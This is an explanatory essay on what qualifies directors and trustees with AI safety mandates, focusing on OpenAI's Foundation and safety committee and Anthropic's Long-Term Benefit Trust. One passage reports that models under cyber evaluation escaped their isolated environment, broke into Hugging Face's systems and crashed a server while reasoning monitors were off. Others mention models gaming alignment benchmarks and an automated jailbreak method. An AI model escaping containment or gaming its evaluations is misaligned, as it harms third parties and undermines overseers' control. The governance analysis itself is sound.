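# Qualifications for directors whose mandate is safety rather than profit

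## What a safety mandate asks of a director

A safety mandate requires a company director, or a trustee who helps control a company, to protect people from harm by its products even when doing so costs the company money. Most directors have no such duty. They oversee a business for its owners, and they consider the safety of strangers mainly because of lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Some directors and trustees are mission guardians, people with a legal duty to a public purpose such as treating the sick or developing AI safely. They sit on the boards of nonprofit hospitals, foundations that control companies, and the American AI developers OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

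Whoever appoints mission guardians has to decide what they should know, what they should have done before and what they should be free of. Five qualifications come up repeatedly in that choice:

- Technical knowledge is an understanding of how the product works and fails, good enough to question the evidence about its safety.
- Risk expertise is experience in finding, measuring and limiting rare, severe harms in large organisations.
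- Independence is freedom from ties of money, employment, friendship or career that would make a director reluctant to say no.
- Business experience is experience of running a large organisation or serving on its board.
- Commitment to the mission is a settled willingness to put the mission first when that is costly.

Few candidates have all five qualifications, and some of the five are hard to find in the same person. For example, the people who understand an AI model best tend to work for the company that built it or own its shares. How much each qualification matters depends on the director's work, which depends on the law that governs the board.

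### What a board does, and for whom

A board of directors chooses and supervises the chief executive, who runs the company and hires and manages everyone else. The board also approves the largest decisions. Directors from outside the company do this part-time, and they learn most of what they know about the business from the executives they supervise.

Open Casebook's *The Basics*, a corporate law textbook, describes two main ways shareholders keep directors faithful. They vote directors in and out, and they can sue directors who breach their fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to use one's power for someone else's benefit. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has two such duties. Under the duty of care, directors must gather and consider the important facts before they decide. Under the duty of loyalty, they must act in good faith for the company and must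 not favour themselves or people with whom they have ties. Companies also often pay directors in shares, as Anthropic pointed out in 2023 when it announced its unusual structure. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so each of these mechanisms pushes directors towards the shareholders' financial interests.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta shareholder tried to widen the duty, arguing in the Delaware Court of Chancery that directors serve diversified investors, who own shares across the whole economy, and so must not enrich one firm in ways that damage the rest. Delaware law has not adopted this view. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, quotes the same court as saying in July 2026 that directors of traditional corporations must perform their duties "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". A director of an ordinary company who wants to hold back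 a profitable but dangerous product therefore has to justify the delay as good for shareholders in the long run, though courts readily accept such justifications.

### Directors of a public benefit corporation

Since 2013 Delaware has offered founders another form, the public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company with shareholders. Section 365(a) of the state's corporation law requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. For thirteen years no court had ruled on what the balancing duty requires of directors.

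The first ruling came on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which did not involve AI. According to the law firm Reed Smith, MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students, was running short of cash in early 2025. Its board formed an independent committee to negotiate new funding with two existing investors, one of whom had two nominees on the board. The investors received debt that they could convert into shares, which would raise their stake from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee's members, mainly alleging that they had not properly checked the market for a better deal.

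In an ordinary company, the plaintiffs would have relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 precedent that requires directors who sell control to seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no such single aim. They "can and must balance" several interests, as the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) put it. Cook then dismissed the claims under a safe harbour in the PBC statute, which treats directors as having met their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment ..." (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). He read the last condition as excluding only corporate waste, roughly a bargain so one-sided that it gives the company's assets away.

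The safe harbour matters for qualifications because being informed and disinterested depends largely on the director. Someone who cannot follow a safety evaluation will struggle to make an informed decision about it, and someone whose wealth rises with the product's success is hardly disinterested. But Delaware directors may rely in good faith on experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care, so a board with no technical members could probably satisfy a court by hiring advisers and listening to them, though meeting the legal standard would not ensure that it made good decisions.

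Simmerman and colleagues conclude that an informed, disinterested board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) should have "significant protection and flexibility". Their firm, Wilson Sonsini, helped to design Anthropic's governance and represents it in its stock market listing, so they have an interest in that reading, but other firms report the holding in *Drakes Landing* the same way. The protection covers a board that gives up revenue for safety and, it seems, a board that looks at the same evidence and chooses the revenue. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* complained about money and did not challenge the balance as a whole. The court also suggested a stricter test, which Reed Smith calls "PBC enhanced scrutiny", but did not apply it. It is still unknown how a judge would treat directors who gave the public benefit almost no weight.

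When Anthropic announced its new structure in 2023, it wrote that public benefit corporation status legally permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to weigh it. Both AI companies have tried to fill that gap by changing who picks the directors.

### OpenAI: a nonprofit in control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. In October 2025 the company reorganised its commercial arm as OpenAI Group PBC under the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the equity, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), but controls the company through a special class of stock. The main terms are in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General and OpenAI, 2025), a signed list of representations. In return for these, the attorney general, who supervises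 the state's charities, agreed not to object to the change. Only the Foundation's board may appoint the PBC's directors, and it may also remove them.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Under the memorandum, its directors owe their duties of care and loyalty to the nonprofit, to its mission and to the public as its beneficiary. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

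The memorandum also changes the duty of the commercial company's own directors. On "safety and security issues" they must consider only the mission, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is much stricter than the PBC statute because it excludes shareholders' interests entirely. Directors still don't always have to choose the least risky option. Since the mission is to benefit humanity, a director could argue that a model's medical or scientific uses outweigh some danger. But the director may not count the quarter's revenue, or the prospect of losing customers to a rival, as a reason in itself.

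The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, is the first to apply this rule. By contract it has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. It can order mitigation measures, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit release. Because the committee can stop a model that has passed every test, its members must be able to judge whether the tests and thresholds are any good, as well as whether a model has met them.

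Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on when a model is safe to release, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and the chief executive or a delegate, not the committee, normally makes the decision, as Stokel-Walker describes. The committee can then intervene, and it has done so. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes testimony by the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that it had twice formally requested a delay. He said its requests for more data had also held a model back on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback. The dates, models and reasons are not public, so it is hard to tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or asked for a little more testing. OpenAI has also not published how it interprets "safety and security", the phrase that sets the scope of the ban on weighing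 money.

### Anthropic: a trust that elects the majority

At Anthropic, a trust has the role that a nonprofit has at OpenAI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in the company. It holds a single Class T share, which carries no economic rights but lets the trust elect and remove four of the seven directors.

Seven co-founders hold another single share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before its stock market listing, describes both shares. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders cannot agree, their share follows the split in the public's votes. Ordinary investors otherwise have very little say.

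The Trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim and has no beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the arrangement as the company's lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its aim is to make sure Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. They say the company can enforce this aim, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. So the parties who can hold a trustee to the public purpose in court are the company that the trustee oversees and the investors whose interests the trustee is supposed to balance.

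Trustees are less involved with AI models than the members of OpenAI's committee are. They receive advance notice of certain major actions and may request information, which the company can withhold on limited grounds such as customer confidentiality. According to the filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). A trustee therefore carries out a safety mandate mostly by choosing directors. Those directors see the company's work more closely, and the board has a safety and risk committee. But they have the ordinary PBC duty, as the S-1 describes it, to weigh shareholders' financial interests alongside public benefit. In a safety decision, a director at Anthropic must therefore consider those financial interests, which a director at OpenAI must ignore, although the statute does not specify how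 much weight to give them.

A release decision might not come to Anthropic's board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit requirement in the prospectus that management defer to the board on such a question. The Trust's power is also limited, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change it without the trustees' consent, a provision that Morley and colleagues call a failsafe. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That may fairly describe what the trustees' powers equip them to do, whoever they are.

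### The work itself

Five tasks follow from these arrangements. The table shows who performs each of them and which qualifications it draws on most.

| Task | At OpenAI | At Anthropic | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge evidence about safety | SSC | Board, with its safety and risk committee | Technical knowledge, risk expertise |
| Set limits in advance | Company policy; SSC can require stricter measures | Company policy, under the board's oversight | Risk expertise, technical knowledge |
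| Approve or stop a release | Chief executive decides; SSC can halt | No explicit rule that the board decides | Risk expertise, independence, commitment |
| Choose and remove the chief executive | PBC board, which the Foundation appoints | Board, with a majority elected by the Trust | Business experience, independence |
| Withstand pressure afterwards | Both boards and the SSC | Trustees and board | Commitment, independence |

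Judging safety evidence is partly a scientist's job. An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows more exactly what a director would need. Models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble were not running on those tests.

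Outsiders don't know whether the SSC heard about any of this at the time. If a director had received the June report, the useful questions would have been whether the monitors were on and what finding would have made the staff stop. Asking them takes some technical knowledge, though far less than building a model does. It also takes the habit of treating a small anomaly as evidence about the whole system, a habit common among people who have investigated accidents.

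Setting limits means deciding which results will stop development or release before anyone has a launch date to defend. OpenAI's framework provides for an update before any model reaches "critical," its highest level of capability. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the company had already rated a model critical for cyberattacks without adding the matching safeguards to the policy. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the policy and slow some training in the meantime. A director can notice that a limit is missing without knowing how to write an exploit. Experience in other industries that set such limits would help, as would the persistence to ask about a missing limit at every meeting until the company sets one.

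Stopping a release is harder than either. The cost of delay is immediate, and the finance department can put a figure on it, while the harm avoided is a probability, often small and highly uncertain. If the director is right to stop the model, nothing visible happens. Skill in reading the evidence helps a director estimate the risk, but acting on that estimate against colleagues who want to ship takes independence and commitment to the mission, and more of both when the evidence is ambiguous.

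The board's most far-reaching power is choosing and removing the chief executive, because that person makes the everyday decisions the board never sees. It is also the power that people from business know best how to use, since they have hired and dismissed executives and have some idea how staff, lenders and large customers will react. OpenAI's board learned how much those reactions matter in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

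A legal scholar whom Fortune (2026) interviewed argues that OpenAI's directors acted for safety when they dismissed Altman in 2023, but that safety ended up worse off because Altman ultimately stayed while the safety-minded directors and leading researchers left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The scholar's point about pressure still holds, because a board that has lost trust in a chief executive for any reason will face the same staff and investors. He adds that OpenAI's directors are no more constrained today than they were in 2023. If he is right, legal design leaves a great deal to the individual directors. Frazier says much the same of Anthropic's trustees, calling their selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

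### How bank supervisors test a director

Banking has the most developed legal method for reducing that gamble. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and assesses the people they appoint to their boards. Its *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) sets out five criteria: experience, a good reputation, independence of mind and the absence of conflicts of interest (a single criterion), enough time for the work, and the collective suitability of the whole board. The bank has the first responsibility for checking a candidate, and the ECB acts as a "gatekeeper", according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. A new appointment triggers an assessment, and a change of role, a renewal or new facts about a sitting director can also trigger one. The guide is not legally binding, but it explains how the ECB applies European and national laws that are.

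The criteria are useful well beyond banks because they keep apart several things that people mix up when they call a director "qualified".

Under its experience criterion, the ECB considers both practical experience and theoretical knowledge. Either can lead to a credential, such as a former job title or a doctorate, but the tasks in the table require skills, and a credential is only evidence of a skill. A doctorate in machine learning makes a person more likely to be able to spot a badly designed safety test, but does not guarantee it, particularly if the degree is twenty years old. Some people without the degree can also spot one. Appointing bodies rely on credentials because they can check them from a distance.

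Independence of mind is a disposition, meaning something a person tends to do even when it is unpleasant, rather than a skill. European bank regulators treat it separately from the formal status of an independent director. The 2026 draft of the *Joint ESMA EBA guidelines on the assessment of the suitability of members*, written by the EU's securities and banking authorities, has a section on how the two interact. A director with no ties to the company may still dislike conflict and go along with the chair, while a founder with a large shareholding may be the most stubborn member of the board. Rules concentrate on ties partly because they are visible before an appointment, whereas temperament mostly shows afterwards.

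Reputation and available time are minimum requirements. A fraud conviction disqualifies a candidate, but a spotless record does not make one honest person a better director than another, and spare hours beyond a certain point add nothing. Ranking suits qualities that keep helping as a candidate has more of them. An appointing body that treats technical knowledge as a minimum for every seat will turn away good judges of risk, and one that ranks candidates by business experience may fill the board with chief executives even though the second or third already adds little. AI companies should pay more attention to directors' time than they do. The members of OpenAI's SSC all serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had staff of its own.

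Collective suitability is the test of whether the board as a whole, rather than each member, has the qualifications it needs. The test works well for technical knowledge, because one director who understands the evaluations can explain them to the others, provided they trust the explanation and ask about it. It also works for risk expertise and business experience, which can be shared in the same way. It does not work for independence, because one director's independence does not remove the conflict of another who owns stock in a major customer, and a conflicted majority can outvote an independent member. The test works only partly for commitment, since one determined director can embolden a hesitant board but cannot win a vote alone.

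Compared with this banking template, the rules for AI companies seem to neglect expertise. OpenAI's memorandum calls for a majority of independent directors at the PBC and yearly training in fiduciary duties for those who sit on both boards. It includes no test of technical knowledge or risk expertise, even for the committee that can halt a model, and no outside body examines the candidates as the ECB does in banking. But none of the banking template's five criteria covers whether a candidate would put a public purpose ahead of the institution's profits. That qualification is the most specific to a safety mandate, and the people who appoint mission guardians have to look for it without a legal model to follow.

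## Who has been appointed at OpenAI and Anthropic, and why

OpenAI and Anthropic have filled these seats a few people at a time, usually publishing a short account of each new member's qualifications. Nine people have served as trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust since 2023, and the Trust has elected four of the company's directors. The OpenAI Foundation's board reached eleven members in September 2026. These 24 appointments involve 23 people, because Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has served at both companies.

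Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have announced no comparable seat. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. The directors of Alphabet, SpaceX and Meta oversee ordinary corporations with no safety mandate.

The two tables below list all 24 seats. The last column of each sorts the published reasons for appointments by the five qualifications. It includes only what the company, an executive or a chair said the person would bring. It leaves out biographical details unless one of them gave those as a reason.

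### Anthropic

| Person | Seat | Background | Reason given | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding trustee, 2023 | Head of the RAND Corporation | One reason for all five founders: character and a deep understanding of AI | Not counted |
| Kanika Bahl | Founding trustee, to January 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | As above | Not counted |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Founding trustee and current chair | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | As above | Not counted |
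| Paul Christiano | Founding trustee, 2023 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | As above | Not counted |
| Zach Robinson | Founding trustee, to January 2026 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | As above | Not counted |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee since 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security | National security experience | None of the five |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Trustee, January to August 2026 | Former California Supreme Court justice | Law, governance and international affairs | None of the five |
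| Ben Bernanke | Trustee since July 2026 | Economist; chair of the Federal Reserve, 2006–2014 | Steered the economy through the 2008 crisis with independence and judgment | Risk, independence |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee since October 2026 | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science | Follows evidence against received opinion; has led large scientific projects | Independence, business |
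| Jay Kreps | Director, May 2024 to May 2026 | Co-founder and head of the software company Confluent | Building technology companies; data infrastructure; commitment to responsible AI | Business, commitment |
| Reed Hastings | Director since May 2025 | Co-founder of Netflix | Leadership, philanthropy, commitment to AI's social problems | Business, commitment |
| Chris Liddell | Director since February 2026 | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; White House official | Helping organisations handle technology and governance when stakes are high | Business |
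| Vas Narasimhan | Director since the first half of 2026 | Physician and head of the drug company Novartis | Bringing new medicines to patients safely in a regulated industry | Risk, business |

Anthropic's own board chose the founding trustees after a year-long search. Anthropic wrote that it wanted thoughtful people of strong character with "a deep understanding of the risks, benefits, and trajectory of AI". Only Christiano did technical research on the subject, at his Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. Matheny ran RAND, a research institute with a long history in American defence policy, and the other three ran charities. Robinson's charity was part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a serious danger, so someone working in philanthropy could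 also have spent years thinking about AI risk.

Of the original trustees, only Shah remains. Matheny and Christiano left first, and Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment. Cuéllar had helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models, so he had more direct experience of AI policy than most of the later trustees. But Shah recommended him for his knowledge of law, governance and international affairs, as AI was becoming a matter of competition between states. Cuéllar left after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

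The other newcomers also came from fields that AI is likely to affect. Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and Anthropic linked his appointment to the growing overlap between AI capabilities and geopolitical risk. It expected Bernanke to advise on how AI changes work and the economy, and to help with its economic research. Stubbs, the first physicist on the Trust, belonged to one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He advises the US government on defence and technology as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he uses AI tools in his research every day and has written about whether other scientists can reproduce research done with them. When he joined, one seat, formerly Cuéllar's, was still empty.

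The Trust has therefore moved away from AI safety and philanthropy and towards national security, law, economics and physics. The shift towards security is smaller than it may seem, since Matheny already ran RAND in 2023 and Anthropic listed national security among the founders' fields. More importantly, the Trust has lost its only AI researcher and two of its three charity heads. Its stated standard has also changed. Anthropic reported that when Bernanke joined, Shah praised his "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" and called that "the standard we look for in Trustees", with no mention of understanding AI. One welcoming statement is weak evidence of a policy, but the Trust has now made four appointments in a row without choosing an AI researcher.

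The Trust has not elected an AI researcher to the board either. This weakens one possible defense of the choice of trustees, which is that they mostly pick directors, so they need to judge people well and can leave knowledge of AI to the board.

Kreps, the first director it chose, had founded a company whose software moves data between computer systems. Anthropic said his experience of building technology companies would help it "prepare for the next phase of growth" and serve business customers. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported the departure of board member Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Hastings was appointed a year later. Shah cited his leadership, his philanthropy and his "commitment to addressing AI's societal challenges", and Anthropic illustrated the last of these with his $50 million gift to Bowdoin College for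 research on how AI will change work, relationships and education. Hastings mentioned safety in his own statement as one of several challenges, but nobody cited knowledge of severe AI risks as a reason for choosing him.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) opens with Liddell's leading part in General Motors' return to the stock market. Four months after he joined, Anthropic filed confidentially for its own listing. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, gave a different reason for the appointment, his career "at the intersection of technology, public service, and governance". Anthropic did not say who elected him, but it was almost certainly the Trust. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now formed a majority, which takes four of the seven seats. The other three directors, chosen by other shareholders,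 are Amodei, her brother Dario, who is chief executive, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

That majority did not last long. *Anthropic*, Palazzolo's organisation chart dated 18 May 2026, still listed Kreps, but he resigned that month. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter. The Trust's directors then held three of the six filled seats, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie. The Trust could have restored its majority by electing someone, but it did not do so for at least four months.

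The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, according to the October filing reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Narasimhan is fairly well qualified for the work. Daniela Amodei credited him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and a drug company has to show evidence of safety before it can sell a medicine. The reasons given for appointing Liddell have less to do with judging such evidence. Neither man is an AI researcher, so the committee has to rely on Anthropic's staff, outside advisers or Dario Amodei for an expert reading of a model evaluation, and Amodei, a former AI researcher, runs the company under review.

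Hastings is the lead independent director. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on Anthropic's nominating committee.

### OpenAI

| Person | Seat | Background | Reason given | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair of both boards | Former co-head of Salesforce; runs the AI company Sierra | – | Not counted |
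| Sam Altman | Both boards | Chief executive of OpenAI | – | Not counted |
| Adam D'Angelo | Both boards, SSC | Head of Quora; former technology chief of Facebook | – | Not counted |
| Paul Nakasone | Both boards, SSC; joined June 2024 | Former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command | – | Not counted |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Both boards; joined March 2024 | Oncologist; former head of the Gates Foundation | Experience of complex regulation | Business |
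| Nicole Seligman | Both boards, SSC; joined March 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony | Experience of complex regulation | Business |
| Zico Kolter | Foundation board, SSC chair; joined August 2024 | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Technical understanding of AI safety and robustness | Technical |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both boards; joined January 2025 | Founder of Global Infrastructure Partners | Leadership, corporate finance, infrastructure investment | Business |
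| David Vélez | Both boards; joined July 2026 | Founder of the digital bank Nubank | Leading a global institution through technological change; philanthropy | Business |
| Robin Vince | Both boards; joined July 2026 | Head of the bank BNY | Leading a global institution through technological change; philanthropy | Business |
| Paul Christiano | Foundation board, SSC; joined September 2026 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; government adviser | Alignment research; testing AI models for government; an independent voice | Technical, risk, independence |

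"Both boards" means the board of the nonprofit Foundation and that of OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, and Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) noted that all but Kolter also had a vote on the company's board. Three more joined over the summer: Vélez and Vince, who sit on both boards, and Christiano, who, like Kolter, attends the company's meetings as a non-voting observer. Nine of the eleven people charged with holding the company to its mission, including its chief executive, therefore also help to run it. D'Angelo is the only director left from the board that dismissed Altman in 2023.

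Most of the reasons OpenAI gave concern the management of large institutions. It recommended Ogunlesi for his "deep leadership experience" and his knowledge of finance, infrastructure and markets (The Star, *Adebayo Ogunlesi joins OpenAI's Board of Directors*, 2025), which are useful to a company that spends heavily on data centres. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) interpreted the choice of Vélez and Vince as preparation for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027. The OpenAI Foundation itself cited their experience with technological change and their charitable work.

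Vince had also been chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs during his 26 years at the bank. Few jobs come closer to what a bank supervisor would call risk expertise. The Foundation mentioned the post in his biography but did not give it as a reason for choosing him, and it did not announce a seat for him on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

When OpenAI set up the SSC in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), the committee could only make recommendations. Four directors, Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, led it, and OpenAI's technical experts were also members. Altman, the chief executive, was therefore helping to oversee the safety of his own company's products. Nakasone joined in June. OpenAI added Kolter in August, saying that it wanted expertise in AI safety and alignment (OpenAI, 2024). By September Altman and Taylor had left, Kolter had become chair, and the committee had gained the authority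 to delay a launch (Fortune, 2024). The reorganisation of October 2025 kept this arrangement, and Kolter told Fortune (2025) that it largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

For two years, until Christiano joined in September 2026, Kolter was the only AI researcher on the committee, and no other member had the training to dispute his interpretation of a test result. Kolter works on robustness, meaning whether a system still behaves properly when someone tries to make it fail. In 2023 his team found an automated way to get past the safeguards of language models. Christiano works on alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the aims its developers intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. The committee can use both kinds of knowledge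 because it has to consider both misuse by outsiders and misbehaviour by the model itself.

The OpenAI Foundation also valued Christiano's work on model testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. He still advises the center but will stay out of matters involving OpenAI. The Foundation described him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". An appointment of this kind was due because OpenAI had already promised that a second director would join Kolter as a non-voting observer within a year. The promise did not require that director to be an AI researcher or one of the field's better-known pessimists.

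With Christiano, the SSC has five known members, two of whom are AI researchers. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has no AI researchers. The SSC also has more formal power, since only it has an explicit right to halt a release. Kolter and Christiano can vote on who sits on the company's board, but unlike their colleagues, they cannot vote on the board's decisions, which include hiring and dismissing the chief executive.

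### Counting the reasons

Fifteen of the 24 appointments come with a reason specific enough to count. The count excludes the five founding trustees, because one sentence covered them all, and the four OpenAI directors for whom the table gives only a biography. Some people count under more than one qualification.

| Qualification | Anthropic trustees (4) | Anthropic directors (4) | OpenAI Foundation directors (7) | Total (15) |
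|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Risk expertise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Independence | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Business experience | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Commitment to the mission | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| None of the five | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Business experience is by far the most common reason for appointment. It applies to all four directors the Trust elected and to five of the seven at OpenAI, so the companies are alike in this despite their different structures. Both were also preparing to go public for part of this period, and investors like to see familiar executives on a board.

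Several of the codes are judgement calls. Experience of complex regulation counts here as business experience, because people acquire it by running large organisations. Counting it as legal knowledge instead would reduce the business total to eight. Kreps's work on data infrastructure could count as technical knowledge, though it has little to do with how an AI model fails. If the five founding trustees counted as technical because Anthropic praised their understanding of AI, technical knowledge would rise to seven appointments out of twenty, still fewer than the ten for business experience. Nakasone's record in cyber defence would probably add one to risk expertise.

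Independence was praised three times, each time as a habit of mind. Daniela Amodei said that Stubbs had followed the data "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Nobody recommended a candidate for having no ties to the company. Anthropic instead makes that a condition of serving as a trustee, and it pays trustees only for their time. Nobody mentioned whether a candidate had friends at the company or hoped to work there.

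Only two appointees, Kreps and Hastings, score for commitment to the mission, and the evidence for both is slight. Daniela Amodei praised Kreps's "commitment to ensuring AI is developed and deployed responsibly" but gave no example of a sacrifice he had made for it. Hastings had at least given money. Vélez and Vince had also supported charities, but the OpenAI Foundation presented this as general philanthropy, without connecting it to safe AI development.

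Fontaine and Cuéllar fit none of the five. Shah wanted them for their knowledge of security, law and international relations, all of which AI may disrupt. Bernanke's knowledge of economics is similar. Anthropic evidently regards understanding the areas AI could harm as a qualification in itself. That has some merit for trustees, who advise on AI's effects on society, but such knowledge does not help anyone decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

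All these reasons come from company announcements welcoming a new colleague, which are written to praise and do not name the candidates who were passed over. An outsider cannot tell whether the Trust approached AI researchers who declined, rejected them for owning shares in AI companies, or never looked for any. It is also unclear how free the Trust was to choose. Four days before Anthropic's public filing in October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described the Trust's rules as undisclosed. Loops had noticed that the charter refers to an unpublished voting agreement, which might commit the Trust to appointing directors in certain ways.

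On the day he joined OpenAI, Christiano published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), in which he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular. He also asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify. OpenAI appointed him knowing his views, and because he has stated them publicly, he will find it awkward to approve a weak safety case later.

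## Technical knowledge

OpenAI and Anthropic seldom choose directors for their technical knowledge. Of the fifteen appointments that came with a specific reason, only Kolter's and Christiano's cited it. Whether two is too few depends on how much a director needs to know, and people who argue about "technical directors" often have different levels in mind:

- At the research level, a person can design safety tests, run them and invent better ones.
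- At the questioning level, a person could not run the tests but knows the usual ways in which they mislead, and can tell a good answer from an evasive one.
- At the summary level, a person can follow a clear account of the results and repeat it accurately, but has no way of finding a fault in it.

Most experienced directors can reach the summary level with some preparation. The questioning level requires more preparation, but not necessarily a career in AI. Someone who has reviewed clinical trials or investigated engineering failures already knows how a small sample or a badly chosen test can mislead, and would mainly have to learn how developers train and test their models.

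### Why directors need to question evidence

The argument for requiring the questioning level has three premises:

1. Safety decisions turn on technical evidence.
2. A director who cannot question that evidence depends on whoever presents it.
3. The presenter is usually management.

If all three are true, a board with no directors at the questioning level leaves safety decisions to the executives it supervises, whatever its formal powers.

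How much danger the public should bear for the sake of a useful product is mostly a question of values, and a doctorate in machine learning gives nobody special authority over it. But directors cannot apply their values to a risk until they have some idea of its size, which is hard to establish. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a more powerful AI system would work against human control. She adds that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

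A disagreement over one of Anthropic's reports illustrates the second premise. The public version of its August 2026 risk report said that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compared this with the private version, which Anthropic had shared with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered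 it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

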